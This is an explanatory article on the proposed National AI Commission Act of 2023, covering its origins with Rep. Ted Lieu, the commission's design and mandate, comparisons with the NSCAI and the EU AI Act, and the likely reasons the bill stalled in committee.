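# The National AI Commission Act of 2023: what it proposed, why it stalled and what the House did instead

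## How the proposal for an AI commission arose, January to June 2023

The National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) was a US House bill that would have created a temporary commission of 20 experts to advise Congress and the President on how to regulate artificial intelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 20 June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat. It went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the same day, and LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *National AI Commission Act* (2023), lists no later action. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

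### How a bill moves through Congress

Bills often die in committee. When a member of the House introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee that handles its subject, but the committee doesn't have to take it up. Committees receive far more bills than they could examine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Each committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, picks the bills that will get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House. If the chair takes no action on a bill, it usually dies without a vote, and the chair doesn't have to give a reason.

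After a bill gets through committee, the leaders of the majority party decide whether it reaches the House floor. They can choose a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but the bill then needs the support of two thirds of the members voting. Or they can have the Rules Committee, which largely acts on their behalf, set terms for a longer debate that ends in a simple-majority vote. Republicans had the House majority in 2023, so Lieu had no control over these decisions.

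The Senate must also pass the same text. Sponsors therefore often look for a senator to introduce a companion bill, a similar or identical measure in the other chamber. The purpose, according to the Senate's glossary entry for *companion bill*, is to get both chambers to consider the matter at the same time. A bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends expires. Senator Bingaman's office told constituents in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010) that this applies even to bills a committee has approved. Supporters who want to try again must reintroduce the bill.

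Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the military. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few "must-pass" bills, so members try to add proposals that would never get floor time of their own. The version for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

### The precedent of 2018

Lieu proposed a blue-ribbon commission, a temporary panel of appointed experts that studies a question and makes recommendations but has no power to make rules. Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), although that count includes panels for organizing anniversaries as well as panels on policy. Legislators turn to a commission when they lack expertise, when a subject falls under several committees, or when the parties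 need somewhere to negotiate in private. Critics say a commission lets members take credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it. A commission can also cost more than $10 million, and Congress is free to ignore its recommendations.

The nearest precedent was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI in defense and national security. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a House bill for it in March 2018. The bill's text, reproduced on the legislative site Bill Sponsor, allowed up to $10 million from the defense budget. The House referred the bill to five committees, which illustrates how AI crosses committee boundaries. Senators Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in May. That bill never left committee, and BillTrack50's *National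 Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) lists it as dead on 31 December.

By then the commission already existed. Congress had created it through section 1051 of the must-pass defense act for fiscal year 2019. At a later hearing of the House Armed Services Committee, which writes the House version of the defense act, the chair welcomed four of the commission's members as coming from "a commission created by this committee". The same act also created commissions on cyberspace and military aviation safety. Of the nine commissions that the Congressional Research Service lists for the Congress of 2021 and 2022, seven were created in annual defense acts. The 118th Congress, in which Lieu introduced his bill, created two commissions in total.

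The NSCAI had 15 members. According to its roster, members of both parties on six congressional committees nominated 12 of them, the Secretary of Defense nominated two and the Secretary of Commerce nominated one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which also included Andy Jassy, then of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, academics and former officials. It delivered an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020. Its *Final Report* of March 2021 ran to more than 700 pages and came with draft legislative text that members of Congress could copy into bills. The report's general message, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, was that the military must adopt AI quickly or risk losing the next big war.

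By then, Congress had already acted on some of the commission's advice. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021. These ranged from testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking to funding AI research outside defense. The next year's act required the Pentagon to report to Congress on what it was doing about the recommendations that concerned it, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

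This is a good record for an advisory body with no powers, but the commission had advantages that a later one might lack. Its supporters in Congress were well placed to act on its advice. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who had worked with Stefanik to establish it, said in a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that he had then championed its proposals in two successive defense acts. The commission's assignment was also mainly to advance American AI, which is easier to agree on than restraining it. The commissioners were more cautious about restraint. *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, credited them with urging impact assessments and an independent auditor for government AI systems, but found that they proposed no substantive limits on the use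 of AI for Congress to enact. They recommended that another task force study legal restrictions.

### Lieu's essay and the two-step plan

Lieu studied computer science at Stanford before attending law school and serving on active duty as an Air Force lawyer, according to *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023). He entered the House in 2015. A profile in TIME described him as one of three members of Congress, out of 535, with a computer science degree.

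On 23 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Representative Ted Lieu published an essay in the New York Times, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*. ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph, as Lieu disclosed in the second. He argued that Congress could not draft a separate bill for every application of AI, and gave his own bill on police use of facial recognition as an example. He and his staff had spent more than two years drafting it with privacy and technology experts, and building a coalition to pass it would take still more time.

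Lieu argued that Congress should leave regulating AI to a dedicated agency, which could move faster than Congress, hire experts and reverse its own mistakes. His model was the Food and Drug Administration. Like AI, a drug's effects on millions of different people are complicated and poorly understood, and Congress dealt with that by creating a regulator. Lieu did not think voluntary guidance would be enough. He praised the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft AI Risk Management Framework, but pointed out that no one was required to follow it.

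Lieu wrote in the essay that a leap from almost no regulation of AI to an entire federal agency "would not pass Congress", so he would begin with a bill for a nonpartisan commission. It would recommend how to structure the agency, what types of AI to regulate and what standards to apply. He thought that a self-driving car needed regulation but a smart toaster perhaps did not. According to a news report that Ted Lieu's office (2023) posted the next day, the commission would come first and a bill to create the agency would follow.

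The comparison with drugs is weaker than Lieu made it sound. Drugs are one class of product with one route to market, but the harms he listed included a multicar crash in San Francisco involving Tesla's driving software, police systems that are less accurate for people with darker skin, and a New York entertainment company that used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. A federal regulator for car safety already existed. In January, Lieu did not address whether a new agency should take over such cases or existing regulators should learn to handle the AI in their own fields. By June, this was among the questions he wanted the commission to study.

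Three days after the essay, Ted Lieu introduced H.Res. 66, a short resolution supporting a congressional focus on AI. ChatGPT wrote the text from a brief prompt telling it to act as Lieu, and his office presented this as the main news in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A House resolution of this kind only expresses an opinion and cannot become law.

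### From designing an agency to asking what is needed

Lieu's reason for wanting a commission soon changed. In January he had wanted one because Congress would not yet accept an agency. At a Washington Post event on 1 February, which Rascon reported for the trade publication MeriTalk, he instead said that Congress had no consensus on AI because many members did not understand what the technology could do. The commission would look at the issues around regulation and then recommend to Congress "how we should regulate artificial intelligence". The remarks Rascon quoted did not mention the agency. Lieu had just gained a seat on the Science Committee, to which the House would later refer his bill.

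By early June he was describing a broader inquiry. FedScoop's *Bill to create bipartisan commission on regulating AI expected later this month* quotes him as wanting a public report with advice on "what kinds of AI we might want to regulate" and how to do so. In the same interview, he said existing agencies needed more regulators who understood the particular risks of AI.

The bill of 20 June followed this wider version and made a new agency one possible result of the commission's work, when it had originally been the purpose. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), announced a commission that would advise on any new office or structure "that may be necessary". Under the text of the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), the commissioners would review how existing agencies divided oversight of AI and whether they were capable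 of it, and only then recommend structures that might be needed.

The bill did not leave the question completely open, however, because it still called for a "binding" approach to regulating AI. The commissioners could have advised against a new agency, but could hardly have advised against regulation without departing from their mandate. Lieu said he wanted to consult experts because members of Congress had to admit how much they did not know about AI. He may also have had a tactical reason, since he had written in January that an agency would not pass, and a bill that did not presuppose one was easier for others to support.

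The endorsements that Lieu's office published with the bill support the same interpretation. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the bill as a way to understand AI before considering how the government might regulate it. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said a centralized authority over advanced systems was critical and hoped Lieu's efforts would succeed. Both could support a commission because its findings were still undecided.

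Buck's support helped more directly, because Republicans controlled every House committee and the floor, and a Democrat's bill without a Republican partner would have had very poor prospects. Buck had campaigned against the power of the large technology companies, and Elkind (2023), in *GOP Rep. Ken Buck warns Congress is 'behind' on AI*, introduced him to Fox News readers as a Republican leading Congress's response to those companies. He and Lieu had already worked together on AI, introducing a bill in April to keep it from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Buck's reasons for wanting a commission differed somewhat from Lieu's. He spoke of a possible risk to national security and of hearing from experts before the government acted.

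Eshoo co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, the one group in Congress devoted to AI. Members had formed the bipartisan caucus in 2017 to educate themselves and their staff about the technology. Eshoo called the bill "an important first step" toward working out what guardrails AI needed. Lieu's office announced that Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, would introduce a companion bill in the Senate.

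## What the bill would have set up

H.R. 4223 is a short bill, and much of it covers who would sit on the commission and who would choose them. It would have placed the commission in the legislative branch and given it 20 members, ten from each party.

### Appointments

Under the bill's published text, the top Republican and top Democrat in each chamber of Congress would have named three commissioners each, after consulting their party's leaders on the relevant committees. In June 2023 these were Speaker Kevin McCarthy and Senator Mitch McConnell for the Republicans, and Representative Hakeem Jeffries and Senator Chuck Schumer for the Democrats. President Biden would have named the remaining eight commissioners. He could have chosen four of them freely, but McCarthy and McConnell would each have given him a list of five names, and he would have had to pick two from each list.

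The Republicans would therefore have had six commissioners chosen by their leaders and four chosen by Biden from the lists, and the Democrats six chosen by their leaders and four by Biden. Biden would have had some say over which Republicans served, since he could pass over six of the ten names. The lists had to come from the party "opposite the Administration", so a Republican president would have chosen from Democratic lists. The commissioners would then have elected two co-chairs, one from each party's appointees.

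In *Designing Congressional Commissions*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Straus (2022) examined the laws behind 168 commissions and found that most were bipartisan but very few had a perfectly even split. He warned that on a controversial subject, an even split can leave neither side with the majority it needs to act. Lieu's bill contained no voting rule, and commissions without one generally decide by simple majority. With all 20 members voting, a recommendation would have needed 11 votes, including at least one from each party's appointees. A report with that support would have carried some weight in a divided Congress, though the commissioners might also have reached 11 votes by keeping their recommendations vague.

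Each commissioner needed a background in at least one of four fields:

- computer science or technical work in AI
- civil society, including civil liberties, ethics and "the creative community"
- industry and workforce
- government, including national security

No field could supply a majority of the 20 members, but one field could still supply ten. The appointers could have given half the seats to technology executives and the other half to former officials, leaving none for civil society. Trade unions had no guaranteed seat either, because workers shared a field with employers. Since five people would have chosen members separately, someone would have had to track the total from each field, but the bill didn't assign that job to anyone.

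Lieu discussed the bill with Buck at Georgetown Law on 22 June 2023, two days after introducing it (*A Conversation on AI Regulation*, 2023). Mintz's *The National AI Commission Act* reports that Lieu said the broad qualifications for commissioners were intentional and gave the President and the congressional leaders "wide discretion" to find the right balance. "There's a level of trust there", he added. In FedScoop's *Reps. Buck and Lieu*, Buck said he would like the commission to include experts from the Bull Moose Project and American Compass, two groups on the political right.

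### The mandate

The commission's general task was to ensure that "through regulation" the United States limited the harms of AI, protected its lead in AI innovation and helped to establish long-term guardrails that reflected "values shared by all Americans". The bill did not rank these goals, and its sponsors stressed different ones. At Georgetown, Buck said that companies would work out how to innovate and that lawmakers only had to make sure the results did not infringe on people's rights. He also said that the country led the world and had to stay ahead.

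In reviewing existing agencies, the commission would also have examined whether their approaches to AI were consistent. Its work on new government structures would have included assessing whether a body could feasibly oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose", a description that fits the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The sponsors did not agree on how the government should be organized to regulate AI. In testimony to Congress in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a new federal agency to license large AI models. Buck told FedScoop that he opposed a single agency because an outside group could capture it too easily, and he wanted to spread oversight across the government. Google took a similar position, while Microsoft and OpenAI favored one regulator. By September, in a conversation published as the Brookings Institution's *Frontier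 AI Regulation* (2023), Lieu was "agnostic" between creating a single agency like the Food and Drug Administration and giving perhaps eight existing agencies more power over AI in their own sectors. He wanted the commission to give reasons for preferring one or the other.

### The risk tiers and the EU's AI Act

Lastly, the commission was to develop a "binding risk-based approach", which would sort uses of AI by how much harm they could do and set stricter duties for the riskier ones. "Binding" described the rules the commission would recommend, not its recommendations.

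The bill asked the commission to identify applications with "unacceptable risks, high or limited risks, and minimal risks". These labels came almost word for word from the EU's draft AI Act, which already distinguished unacceptable, high, limited, and low or minimal risk in 2021, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) explained. The National Law Review noted that the bill was introduced just after the European Parliament approved its amendments to the AI Act on 14 June 2023.

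In the EU, each label now has legal consequences. According to the European Commission, the Act bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. From December 2027, companies will have to assess the risks of many such systems, document how they work, log their activity and arrange human oversight before selling them. The next level mainly requires disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The Council of the European Union still calls this level "limited risk", while the Commission now uses "transparency risk". Spam filters and video games fall into the lowest level, for which the Act adds no rules.

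Lieu's bill borrowed its risk labels from European law but left the commissioners to decide which applications belonged in each tier and what their makers would have to do. It also grouped "high or limited risks" together, which left it unclear whether the drafters wanted three tiers or four. Under European law, high-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements before sale, while limited-risk systems carry a duty to inform people.

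At the Brookings Institution, Lieu described his own rough sorting of AI. He compared most AI to an ocean that lawmakers could ignore, and the AI that might need rules to a small lake. He divided the second category into three groups: AI that could destroy the world, for instance by launching nuclear weapons or helping terrorists make a virus; AI that could kill individuals, such as a faulty self-driving car; and AI that causes widespread harm without killing anyone, such as biased software for hiring or lending. He thought the last group was the hardest to deal with. These groups are based on the kind of harm and don't match the European risk levels neatly, since a biased hiring tool and a faulty safety component in a vehicle can both be high-risk under the AI Act.

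He also didn't intend to copy the whole European law. At Georgetown he said that the commission would give the United States time to see how the AI Act performed, and that "if it's really great then we might try to copy it". He told FedScoop that he understood the draft to discourage AI from analyzing human emotions, which he called "just really stupid". The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and classes other uses as high-risk.

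The bill would also have required the commissioners to build on earlier federal work. Lieu preferred to start with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. At Georgetown he suggested making parts of it mandatory, which was the most specific indication he gave there of what binding rules might look like. The sponsors disagreed more about the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that included protection from discrimination by algorithms. Lieu strongly supported it, but Buck said it had "some woke items" that would not win bipartisan support.

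### The timetable

If the bill had become law on the day Lieu introduced it, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All members appointed | 45 days after enactment | 4 August 2023 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 19 August 2023 |
| Interim report | Six months after all members are appointed | 4 February 2024 |
| Final report | Six months after the interim report | 4 August 2024 |
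| Follow-up report | One year after the final report | 4 August 2025 |
| Closure | 30 days after the follow-up report | 3 September 2025 |

The reports could have come sooner than this only if the appointers or the commissioners had finished before their deadlines. This schedule also assumes that both chambers passed the bill in a day, which does not happen with bills of this kind. The six months for the interim report would have started only once all 20 members were in place, so one leader who was slow to name three people could have delayed every report. The bill contained no penalty for late appointments.

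The schedule would have been tight even without such delays. A new commission can take six months or more to appoint its members, hire staff and find offices, according to Straus. Lieu's commission would have had to hire staff while preparing an interim report with proposals for any "urgent regulatory or enforcement actions". The final report, with a complete framework for regulating AI, would have been due less than 14 months after enactment. The NSCAI, the earlier commission on AI in national security, took about two and a half years from its creation to its final report.

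Buck seemed to want the commission to start more slowly and last longer than the bill provided. In Fox News' *GOP Rep. Ken Buck discusses push for new AI commission*, he said that Congress should pass the bill quickly but "take our time in putting the commission together", which is hard to reconcile with the bill's 45-day limit. He also wanted to keep the commission in place long enough to see results from new laws and regulations. He thought Congress had failed to do this with the internet. The follow-up report partly met his wish, although the drafters limited it to necessary adjustments and later developments.

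The dates also weaken Lieu's plan to learn from Europe, because the commission could have studied the text of the EU's AI Act but would have had very little evidence of how it worked. The European law entered into force on 1 August 2024, three days before the final report would have been due. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, two days before the deadline for the follow-up report. The duties for high-risk uses will not apply until more than two years after the commission would have closed.

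Some people feared that a commission would delay regulation, so the bill included a clause stating that Congress could still pass any AI laws it considered necessary before the reports came out. The clause was only a reassurance, because Congress already had that power.

### What the text left out

The bill does not define AI, though its drafters could have referred to the definitions Congress had already written into the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). Lieu's remarks at Georgetown suggest a possible reason. If Congress tried to regulate AI immediately, he said, "I'm not sure we could even define it." An advisory body needs a legal definition less than a regulator does, because it cannot punish anyone for breaking a rule. Without a definition, the commissioners would have had to decide what their subject covered.

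The commission would also have had no power to subpoena documents or testimony. Federal agencies would have had to supply information on request, but private companies, which knew the most about the newest AI models, would not. If the commission could not get what it needed, it could only have notified the responsible committees of Congress and "appropriate investigative authorities". Straus found the same clause in the law that created a commission on wartime contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted only 12 commissions since 1989 that had subpoena power. One was the cyberspace commission that Congress created in the same defense act as the NSCAI, so lawmakers had recently been willing to grant the power for a technical subject.

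The bill provided no money, so Congress would have had to fund the commission in a separate spending bill. By contrast, the act that created the NSCAI also earmarked its funding (Edwards, 2018, *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*). A commission's costs depend mostly on how many paid staff it has and how long it lasts, and Lieu's would have had a staff director and run for two years. Agencies could have lent it employees, but a commission generally can't accept donations unless its law allows them.

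As with most commissions, Congress would have had no duty to vote on the recommendations, but there are exceptions. Five times, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had a commission list military bases to close and set up a fast-track procedure for considering the list. That spared members the blame for failing to save a base in their district. A similar procedure would have been harder to agree on for AI, because Congress would have been committing to a quick vote on an entire system of regulation before anyone knew what it contained. Lieu did not ask for one, and said at Georgetown that Congress could adopt, reject or modify the recommendations.

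The bill's most awkward omission was a requirement for openness, which Lieu presented as one of the main reasons for having a commission. At the Brookings Institution, he said that if he talked privately to 37 AI experts, the public would not know what they had told him. He said the commission would be "fully transparent", and people would know whom its members had talked to, what information they had relied on and how they had reached their conclusions. But the bill only required the commission to send its reports to Congress and the President. It did not require anyone to publish them, hold a public hearing or disclose whom the commissioners had met.

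The NSCAI's history shows why transparency laws matter for such a commission. In its first year, the NSCAI opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public, according to the privacy group EPIC, which sued for access. In December 2019 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to answer Freedom of Information Act requests because Congress had placed it in the executive branch, as Bloomberg Law's *‘Secret’ Artificial Intelligence Commission Subject to FOIA* (2019) reported. In June 2020 the same judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act also applied. Lawfare explained that this law requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their records. The NSCAI then scheduled its first public plenary meeting for 20 July 2020, EPIC (2020) reported, almost two years after Congress had created it.

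Lieu's bill put its commission in the legislative branch, where probably neither law would have applied. The commissioners could still have worked in the open, and a report sent to the whole of Congress would probably have become public. But they could also have withheld the information Lieu promised about their meetings and sources. Congress has sometimes exempted a commission from the advisory committee law while still requiring public hearings or a public report, so the drafters had examples to follow. A committee could have added a disclosure requirement with a short amendment.

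### The endorsements

Ted Lieu's office published ten endorsements with the bill, and the endorsers wanted different things from a commission. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute wanted a central authority over advanced AI, whose risks he compared to those of nuclear weapons and pandemics. Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was more concerned with harm to democracy, consumers, financial markets and workers. She thought a commission to advise on regulation and on a possible new agency "just makes sense". Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said Congress needed to act on AI immediately, and saw the commission as a way to plan for the next decade at the same time.

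Several endorsers praised qualities that the text did not guarantee. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected the bill to ensure public participation, but it had no provision for public hearings or comments. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, valued the commission's independence, which he thought vital for avoiding rules that excessively favored established companies. Yet people from those companies could have held up to half the seats. Michael Karanicolas of the University of California, Los Angeles, was more cautious, welcoming the bill as a step toward the binding legal guardrails he wanted but saying the real test would come with the commission's findings.

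Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, liked the bill partly because it would bring the technology industry "to the table". Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), did not endorse it. But in a statement the same day, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, thanked members of Congress for "gathering information before writing regulations" that could affect American leadership in AI (CCIA, 2023). He asked that any eventual rules not slow innovation by American companies.

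## Why the bill never left committee

Eight more members joined Buck and Eshoo as cosponsors of H.R. 4223, bringing the total to ten, five from each party, according to the U.S. Congress record. The cosponsors ranged from Pramila Jayapal, who then chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, to Rob Wittman, a senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee. The Science Committee does not appear to have held a hearing or a vote on the bill. Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* reported in February 2024 that the bill "never moved."

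Schatz apparently never introduced the Senate companion. Lieu's office had announced in June 2023 that Schatz would, and on 27 July Lieu was still telling the House that Schatz "will" carry the bill. Anna Lenhart of George Washington University kept a list of AI bills, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023), which usually gave both bill numbers for proposals before both chambers. The 24 October version gave only a House number for Lieu's commission. Lieu does not seem to have reintroduced the bill after January 2025.

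Most bills in that Congress ended the same way. Members introduced 19,316 of them, according to Rogers's (2025) review of the session for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Legis1 counts 274 that became law, or about 1.4%. The true success rate is somewhat higher because lawmakers often bundle several bills into one large package, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session* described, and the absorbed bills do not count as enacted. Even so, H.R. 4223 was very unlikely to become law when it was introduced, and its failure hardly needs a special explanation. It is a little more surprising that a bill with support from both parties, and from both the technology industry and its critics, did not get a hearing.

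### Possible causes

Neither the sponsors nor the committee seems to have explained publicly why the bill stalled. Lieu came closest in September 2024, when he mentioned "a lot of chaos", according to Axios' *Rep. Ted Lieu's AI plans* (2024), but he was answering a question about what the House task force on AI had accomplished, not about H.R. 4223. The causes therefore have to be inferred from the timing of events and from what the people involved said about AI more generally.

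Lieu lacked help from the Republican leaders who controlled the House. In July 2023, Mintz noted that they had shown no sign of supporting the bill. Later that month, Lieu asked Speaker McCarthy for a vote on it in a five-minute floor speech. The Congressional Record printed the speech as *Bidenomics* (Lieu, 2023), because Lieu began by praising the President's economic record and accusing Republicans of focusing on jailing women who conceal abortions. That opening was unlikely to persuade a Republican Speaker, and McCarthy did not schedule a vote.

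The best-supported explanation is that a sponsor from the minority party needed a Republican with power over the schedule to take up his bill, and there is no sign that one did. This doesn't explain why nobody with that power wanted to help. The leaders' silence doesn't prove that they opposed the bill, since they say nothing about most bills. They also had something to gain from it, because McCarthy would have had a say in filling five of the commission's 20 seats.

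Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Science Committee, may have disliked Lieu's bill because it called for binding rules and borrowed its risk tiers from Europe. In an opening statement, he warned that rushing to regulate AI could damage innovation and American leadership. He called the EU's approach "particularly prescriptive" and preferred the voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which his committee had helped bring about.

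But much of the same statement could have been an argument for the commission. Lucas said he was not against all regulation and wanted Congress to approach new requirements "methodically and openly". A year of expert study that built on earlier federal work would have been a fairly methodical approach. He also complained that senators were making "an end run around the normal committee process" by meeting technology companies in private. He may therefore have been reluctant to hand the question to 20 outsiders, but he did not mention H.R. 4223 and may never have given it much thought.

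The private meetings he was complaining about were part of a rival plan from Lieu's own party. On 21 June 2023, the day after Lieu introduced his bill, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced his SAFE Innovation framework. He planned a series of "AI Insight Forums", where invited experts would brief senators before they drafted legislation. Both men wanted expert advice first and a broad bipartisan law afterwards, but Schumer could start without an act of Congress. Mintz warned that Schumer's plan might frustrate Lieu's.

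When an audience member at Georgetown asked about this, Lieu pointed out that Schumer had not introduced any legislation and said of the forums, "sounds like a commission to me". The first point was fair, as Lenhart also found that Schumer's framework contained no concrete policies. But the second could have worked against Lieu, because senators who already had something like a commission had less reason to create one by law.

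Schumer's plan explains the missing Senate companion bill better than it explains the stall in the House. Schatz, a Democrat, may have decided to wait rather than promote an alternative to his own leader's project. Schumer had no such influence over Lucas or McCarthy, and House Republicans who disliked Schumer's closed meetings could have taken up Lieu's bill as a better way to do the same thing.

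Several later events probably hurt the bill's prospects, but they came too late to explain why it stalled in its first months. The House removed McCarthy as Speaker on 3 October 2023, after the bill had spent 15 weeks in committee. Republicans then took three weeks to agree on a successor, which paralyzed Congress, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill stunner* (2023). The same article counted just 20 bills signed into law that year. A vacant speakership mainly stops business on the House floor, and H.R. 4223 was still in committee. After Mike Johnson became Speaker, the committee still had 14 months to take it up.

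At the end of October, Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that covered safety testing, security and fraud. Some members may have felt less urgency after that. But the order could just as well have strengthened the case for a commission, because a president can't create a new regulator or a comprehensive set of binding rules for private companies without Congress.

Lieu had also lost four of his ten cosponsors by January 2025. Buck and Eshoo, the two original cosponsors, both left the House, Buck by resigning in March 2024 and Eshoo by retiring at the end of the Congress. Abigail Spanberger and Marcus Molinaro had left too. These departures help explain why Lieu did not try again, but the bill had already been idle for nine months when Buck resigned.

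On 20 February 2024, Johnson and Jeffries created a task force of 24 House members on AI, with Lieu as its Democratic co-chair. Lieu could then work on the same questions without passing a law, and pressing for a commission as well would have meant arguing that his own task force was not enough. That is a good explanation for the bill's last ten months, but not for the eight months before the task force existed. By the time the task force was announced, efforts to pass AI legislation in general had stalled despite a year of forums and proposals, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). Since Lieu's bill was one of many in the same position, there is less need for an explanation specific to it, such as a personal objection from Lucas.

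### The lack of a larger bill to carry it

The earlier commission on AI and national security had become law as one section of the annual defense act, while the separate bills for it died. Lenhart wrote that this was typical, and that most provisions for task forces, councils and reports pass inside larger packages and often don't need to be reintroduced. The 118th Congress worked in much the same way and rushed at the end. With two weeks left, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* counted only 137 laws, half of the final total.

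Neither of the defense acts that this Congress passed included Lieu's commission. Its subject made inclusion harder, because a commission on military AI clearly belongs in a defense act, and the Armed Services Committee had wanted one, but no must-pass bill is an obvious place for a commission on rules for hiring software and chatbots. Wittman's support might have helped, given his seat on Armed Services, but adding an unrelated proposal to a must-pass bill usually requires the consent of the same leaders who had shown no interest in H.R. 4223. The proposal may therefore have failed to get into a larger bill partly because it lacked support.

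### Would a commission have delayed regulation?

Some supporters of AI regulation had reason to be unenthusiastic about a commission because it could delay the rules. Robert Seamans of New York University treated the bill as a sign of slow progress in *AI Regulation Is Coming To The U.S., Albeit Slowly* (Seamans). Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted concrete rules immediately. By September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already published a framework for an independent body that would license models such as GPT-4, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had introduced a bill to license the largest online platforms.

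Lieu responded by pointing to the clause in the bill that left Congress free to legislate before the commission reported. He made the same point to UCLA Blueprint (2023), which described his bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons as a particularly urgent priority in the meantime. Mintz also thought immediate rules and a longer study could complement each other.

This answers only the legal part of the objection. Members who did not want to vote on an AI bill could still have said they were waiting for the experts, an argument Lieu had given them by doubting that Congress could define AI yet. He was willing to pass narrow bills on dangers he considered obvious, but he wanted comprehensive legislation to come after the commission.

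In hindsight, the delay would have mattered little. If the bill had become law when Lieu introduced it, the final report would have been due in August 2024. In September 2024, Lieu doubted that Congress would pass "some massive 5,000 page AI bill" that year, according to HR Brew's *Comprehensive legislation governing AI technology unlikely this session, lawmaker says* (2024). There was no comprehensive law for a commission to delay. The objection is stronger for narrower rules like those Torres wanted, but even without a commission, Congress had not passed any significant regulation of AI by February 2024.

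### Would it have repeated existing work?

Another problem Lenhart raised was that some of the many councils, task forces and reports members were proposing in 2023 overlapped with work Congress had already ordered in the defense acts for fiscal years 2021 and 2023. She warned members not to ask "underfunded and understaffed agencies" to repeat work that was complete or in progress. She added that a president can usually set up advisory committees and interagency groups without a new law.

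Lenhart's criticism covered the whole group of bills, but it fits some better than others. Senator Michael Bennet's bill would have created a task force, drawn largely from federal agencies, to study the government's own use of AI. Lieu's commission would have burdened agencies less, because it would have had its own staff and asked them mostly for information. Its main assignment, a binding framework for the whole economy, also went beyond those earlier laws. A president could have appointed a panel to study this, but Republicans in Congress would have had little reason to trust a presidential panel's advice. The first part of the commission's mandate, a review of how agencies oversaw AI, was more open to the charge of duplication. Lenhart thought it reasonable to use such bodies for long-term or existential threats.

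Another worry was that the panel would be "too beholden to industry," as a critic interviewed by UCLA Blueprint put it. The critic preferred open conversations to closed-door meetings with invited guests. The bill did little to settle these concerns, since it let one field fill half the seats and did not require public hearings.

### New proposals for commissions in 2026

Members of Congress have kept proposing commissions, so the bill did not stall simply because they had grown tired of them. On 11 March 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*. Their commission would study how AI changes the economy and recommend legislation on education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes. It would also consider energy for data centers, research funding, robotics and safety rules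 for self-driving vehicles, but it would have no mandate to design a general system for regulating AI.

This narrower purpose makes the bill easier for companies to support. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* listed Google, IBM, Workday, think tanks and five universities among the bill's backers. A Microsoft vice president called it "a pragmatic, bipartisan path forward", according to MeriTalk.

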